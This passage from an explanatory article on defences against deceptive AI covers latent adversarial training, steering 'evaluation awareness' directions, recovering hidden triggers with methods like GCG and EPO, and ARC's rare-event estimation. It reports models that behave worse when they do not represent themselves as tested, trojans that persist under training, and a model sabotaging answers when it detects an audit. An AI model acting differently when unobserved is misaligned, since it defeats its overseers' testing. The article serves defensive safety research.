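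A control experiment makes this success harder to interpret. When they trained the model to *agree* with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, it eventually stopped complying with harmful requests too, but its general ability collapsed. So a low attack rate can partly reflect damage to the model. In the main version of the training, the model kept nearly all its general ability for 30 steps, then began to lose it.

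### Changes with a stated meaning

In all these experiments, a program chose the perturbation because it caused harm, and any interpretation of it came afterwards. Researchers can also choose the meaning first. For a deceptive model, the most important situation to simulate is real deployment, which nobody can reliably fake in text. But if the model internally represents the difference between deployment and a test, it may be possible to set that representation directly.

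The usual method is to collect activations from test-like and deployment-like prompts and subtract one average from the other. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B, and the resulting direction separated real evaluations from deployment prompts. The direction also correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests, so those evaluations may provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it represents its situation as real.

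Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed behaviour by editing the model's weights along a direction of this kind, instead of adding the direction to the activations. On a set of harmful requests, the share of answers in which Qwen3-32B reasoned about being tested fell from 13% to zero. On some realistic tasks, the same edit doubled how often the model carried out harmful instructions. The effects differed in other models, and in some cases pushing them toward test awareness made them more compliant.

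Anthropic has used the approach on its own models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one evaluation until researchers subtracted the direction that represents being evaluated, after which it showed such behaviour 8% of the time. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing such directions in a later Claude model also increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse. The researchers found these failures, which ordinary tests had missed, without constructing a convincing deployment.

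Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had less success in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and added it to the activations of four open models. Pushing toward "evaluator" made the models remark on being tested more often, while pushing toward "real user" changed little. However, the models rarely made such remarks even without a push, and the team didn't measure whether they behaved worse. Strong pushes broke some models, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. Jermyn's size limit should prevent this kind of uninformative failure.

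All four projects used the direction to study or test models. LAT would then train the model to behave well while the direction is applied.

### If no small change reveals the switch

Jermyn raised the serious objection that a model's computation may be arranged so that no permitted change reveals the switch. The Surgeon would then find nothing, and a dangerous model would pass. Jermyn thought this unlikely in models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, because researchers have found readable concepts inside many kinds of network. A deceptive model might be different, and Jermyn, like Hubinger, answered that the method has to work before deception takes hold. Jermyn expected early deception to be simple, with a part that detects training and a switch connected to it. If LAT runs from the beginning, the Surgeon can find the switch while that is still easy.

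A reader asked whether LAT might push a network toward such an arrangement even if the model isn't deceptive. Another replied that the model would need to know and control its own activations, which is very hard. But training changes the weights whether or not the model intends anything. A network without the rule satisfies the objective just as well as one that has the rule where the permitted perturbations can't reach it. Casper and colleagues' strengthened trojans show that training under perturbations can leave a hidden rule stronger than before, though they don't show that training puts the rule out of reach.

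None of these experiments tests Jermyn's answer. Casper and colleagues implanted their trojans before LAT began, and the later teams started from models that had already finished their main training. Most of the models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody had reason to think they were protecting an aim of their own. A real test would require running LAT throughout the training of a model that would otherwise become deceptive. If He and colleagues' estimate holds at that scale, this would at least triple the computation needed for training.

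## Telling whether a description matches a real situation

A statement about inputs or a change to activations may not match any real situation. Training against such a pseudo-input can make a good model worse without making it safer, which may be one reason models refuse more harmless requests after latent adversarial training (LAT).

Developers can restrict the search to realistic internal states, try to write an input that fits the description, or estimate the model's failure rate without finding a failing input.

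### Keeping the search realistic

The size limit *ε* in LAT confines the adversary's search to a ball, which treats every direction alike. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the AI safety research that this funder, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to support, criticises this choice. The search would miss any real inputs that produce activations far from all those in the training data, which Open Philanthropy thought particularly likely for inputs that cause rare, egregious behaviour.

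The ball can also be too generous, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that over ordinary text they have a standard deviation of 10 along a "wide" direction and 0.1 along a "narrow" one. A ball of radius 1 then makes both kinds of mistake:

| Change to the activations | Size in standard deviations | Ball of radius 1 | Ellipsoid of two standard deviations |
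|---|---|---|---|
| 15 along the wide direction | 1.5 (realistic) | Excludes it | Allows it |
| 1 along the narrow direction | 10 (unrealistic) | Allows it | Excludes it |

Enlarging the ball doesn't help. A radius of 15 would allow the realistic change, but it would also allow a change of 150 standard deviations along the narrow direction.

Open Philanthropy suggested replacing the ball with an ellipsoid, which is wide where real activations vary a lot and narrow where they vary little. In the example, a change of *a* along the wide direction and *b* along the narrow one is allowed if

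(*a*/10)² + (*b*/0.1)² ≤ 2².

With more directions, the sum gets one such term for each, and the ellipsoid's size becomes harder to choose than in two dimensions. In a small model with 512 directions, the squared distance between two unrelated real states averages 2 × 512 = 1,024 in these units, so they typically lie about 32 standard deviations apart. An ellipsoid of two standard deviations around one real state would contain hardly any others. An ellipsoid of 32 would reach them, but the adversary could then move all 32 in a single direction, which is extremely unrealistic. The adversary would need a limit on each direction as well as on the total.

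A worse problem is that the ellipsoid gets its shape from ordinary data. If an activation changes only when a trigger is present, and the trigger never occurs in the data, the standard deviation along that direction is zero. The ellipsoid then allows no change in that direction, so the adversary can't change the activation as the trigger would, although it could within a large enough ball. Developers could give every direction a minimum width, but they would have to guess its size.

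The guide also suggests defining the region with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" drawn from many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as French text or a refusal. Developers could then limit how many features the adversary changes. With a limit of three, the adversary might strongly activate "the year is 2030" and "this is a live server" and leave the rest unchanged. Statistics on which features occur together in real text could narrow the region further.

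This kind of change is easier to interpret than an arbitrary perturbation because the names of the features describe the input. But an autoencoder also learns from data, so it probably has no feature for a trigger absent from that data. Current autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, and the errors seem to matter.

Published work on LAT doesn't seem to have tested either region yet. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) still used a ball in its LAT runs, with the same radius of 6 for the word embeddings and for layers 8, 16 and 24.

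Parulekar and Liu (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They rescaled activations as the ellipsoid requires, though to measure rare outputs and not to train a model. In the small language models they studied, activations along a few directions were orders of magnitude larger than along the rest, so the gap between 10 and 0.1 is plausible. They also found that a bell curve described the rescaled activations poorly, typically giving about five times the error of a distribution that makes extreme values more common in their tuning runs. Real states therefore lie far from the average more often than one would expect from the standard deviations alone.

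### Writing an input that fits

The best proof that a description matches something real is an input that fits it. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak named the search for such inputs "eliciting bad contexts". They imagined a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of a related context in which it would lie or put a security hole in code. An honest model would say what that context is. Finding it in a dishonest model probably requires access to the model's internals, but checking the result only requires running the model on the text and seeing what it does.

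Bloom proposed starting from a change to the activations that brings out hidden behaviour. Researchers could search a large body of ordinary text for passages that produce similar activations, or adjust a text step by step until it produces them. Either method would turn a pseudo-input of the kind LAT uses into a real input, although the text might look nothing like the context they started from. The three wrote at the time that no approach to the problem worked yet.

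They also conceded that it may be harder for a model to construct a bad context than to detect that one exists. The RSA-2048 rule is the extreme case, because the model can specify exactly what input is needed but can't produce it. They didn't think this difficulty was most of the problem in practice, and expected that solving the other cases would remove a lot of risk. That seems reasonable for a model that reacts to signs of an audit, since people can write those, but it is less reassuring for a deceptive model that has chosen its trigger because nobody can produce it.

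*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests current methods on 715 tasks. In 205 tasks, the method has to write fluent text that strongly activates a given autoencoder feature. In another 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. The last ten use models with a hidden trigger, which the method has to recover from the bad behaviour alone.

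One existing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to find the single token (a word or part of a word) whose replacement helps most, replaces it and repeats. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) does the same but penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The team added two variants of EPO. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 steps, and in the other, a second model regularly fills in new text around the tokens that contribute most. The team compared all four methods with asking GPT-4o to write the text.

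On the feature tasks, EPO produced stronger activations than GPT-4o for 97% of features, and stronger than the best examples from a training corpus for 95%. The variant that fills in text did better than plain EPO on 60% of features and worse on 37%. GPT-4o did best on the stories. EPO did worse there, and its text sometimes relied on strange shortcuts. For example, when the aim was to make the model call a healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound", EPO wrote a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which fits "rash" as a skin condition.

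The hidden triggers were much harder to recover. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Half a password doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the search can't measure whether it is getting closer. Both methods also failed completely on a model that gave wrong answers when a system log showed that someone was auditing it. For a model that misbehaved after reading recent news, EPO's invented headlines scored 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to the real trigger.

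The results changed when the team gave EPO a better target. They used examples of the audit trigger to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and had EPO search for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. This text made the model give wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. So researchers may be able to turn an internal direction into text once they have the right one. But the team needed examples of the trigger to find that direction, and a developer facing an unknown trigger has none. LAT finds harmful directions without such examples, so an obvious next experiment is to give those directions to EPO.

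### Which inputs should count

Finding a failing input shows that the description matches some input, but not that the model has a hidden flaw. One reader of the proposal by Irving, Bloom and Korbak objected that with enough optimization, an attacker can make any language model say almost anything. The reader cited an estimate that an attacker who controls the internal representation of a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Ordinary text gives an attacker less control, but still enough that no model could meet the standard "no context leads to bad behaviour". That standard would therefore break Christiano's requirement that a good model be able to pass.

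The reader suggested looking at what the model does after the first bad output. A model that produces one bad token and then recovers is less worrying than one that keeps taking bad actions, as it would if it were carrying out a plan to take power. Irving agreed that the objection was serious, but thought this definition incomplete because it considers only outputs, and a strong jailbreak might also push a well-meaning model into a long series of bad actions. Irving wanted to add a condition on the inputs, that the model should be unlikely to get into such a state when nobody is choosing inputs to push it there, and asked whether anyone had a good definition of this kind.

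Open Philanthropy had similar difficulty defining inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident. It suggested using inputs that people had given to a model, excluding those from attackers, or accepting only text to which a language model assigns a fairly high probability. However, records of past use can't contain a trigger that depends on future events. Fluency is also a weak guide to whether a situation is real, since a con artist's message may be fluent. Attackers are part of real deployment, so a developer who excludes their inputs when looking for hidden aims still has to deal with those inputs separately.

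### Estimating the risk without an input

A developer who only needs to know how likely a model is to fail may not need a failing input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, works on this problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call it low-probability estimation. Given a model *M*, a precisely specified distribution of inputs and a test *C* that returns 1 for a bad output, the task is to estimate

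*P*(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1)

when this probability is too small to measure by running *M* on random inputs. It is the same overall failure rate that Hubinger's overseer had to judge, but here an algorithm calculates it.

Estimating the probability of an output can be easier than finding an input that produces it. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 value of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but the outputs behave as though they were random, so each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

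Wu and Hilton tested four methods of estimating the probability of a rare event on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and the event was that the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular unlikely one. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs.

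Two of the methods used importance sampling, which generates inputs that favour the rare event and then reweights the results to correct for this. If the new generator produces an input a thousand times as often as the original, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other two used activation extrapolation, which estimates the event's probability without searching for failing inputs. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), takes the activations from *n* random inputs and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It pairs every part with every remainder, which gives *n*² artificial states, and counts how many produce the token. These states are also pseudo-inputs, since no known text produces most of them. QLD assumes that the parts and remainders vary independently, which may be false.

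Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. The fourth method, which fits a bell curve, barely beat a constant guess. But importance sampling works only if the search finds failing inputs, and training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in extrapolation. Open Philanthropy also preferred extrapolation in its guide, because it might work when a behaviour is too rare, or its conditions too complex, for a search to find. Open Philanthropy asked for experiments on events common enough to measure by brute force, so that researchers can check the estimates.

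Parulekar and Liu revisited the same test in 2026 and questioned the ranking. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, and a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because none of the sampled inputs produced them.

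Their own method starts with artificial states drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations. It keeps the states that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and changes the copies at random while favouring realistic states. It then raises the threshold for keeping a state and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass in each of seven rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁷. Like Hubinger's revision for statements, this method gives each state a probability, whereas the ellipsoid only allows or forbids it.

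On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to overestimate. An underestimate can let a dangerous model pass safety testing, and an overestimate penalizes a good one. Some of the new method's worst underestimates arose because the fitted distribution still made extreme states too rare, so the method also depends on knowing which internal states are realistic.

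All these estimates also depend on the distribution of inputs. To catch a deceptive model, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least some probability, and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident. With the RSA-2048 rule, random digits would spell out both factors with a probability below one in 10⁶⁰⁰, which the estimator would have to distinguish from zero. The probability is much larger if the distribution allows for someone publishing the factors, but then somebody has to judge how likely publication is, as in Hubinger's version.

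### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has since moved to simpler networks, where it can prove more. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conjecture behind this work, the "matching sampling principle". It holds that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" method can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. This is meant to hold on average over networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, which is the assumption deceptive models exploit.

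In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirmed the conjecture for one simple case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Their method starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the same quantities for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. It also calculates corrections for how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

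With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method had roughly 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. They did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while that many samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

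These networks had random weights. A hidden rule is a structure that training has put into the weights, so a method that treats them as random would probably miss it. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the methods for random networks, describes doing the same for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record structure as training adds it, because that structure may be impossible to find afterwards. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If a network were scrambled this way, any inspection of the finished weights would fail, and so would any latent adversarial training (LAT) adversary. ARC's staff don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use recorded structure in an estimate.

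They have also done little work on realistic inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down. They think it is safe to learn that distribution from samples, because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers but hasn't shaped the world to do so. This argument is less convincing when attackers write some of the inputs.

If ARC succeeded, developers could train a model directly to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, and would no longer need an adversary. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI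 makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning this within a year.
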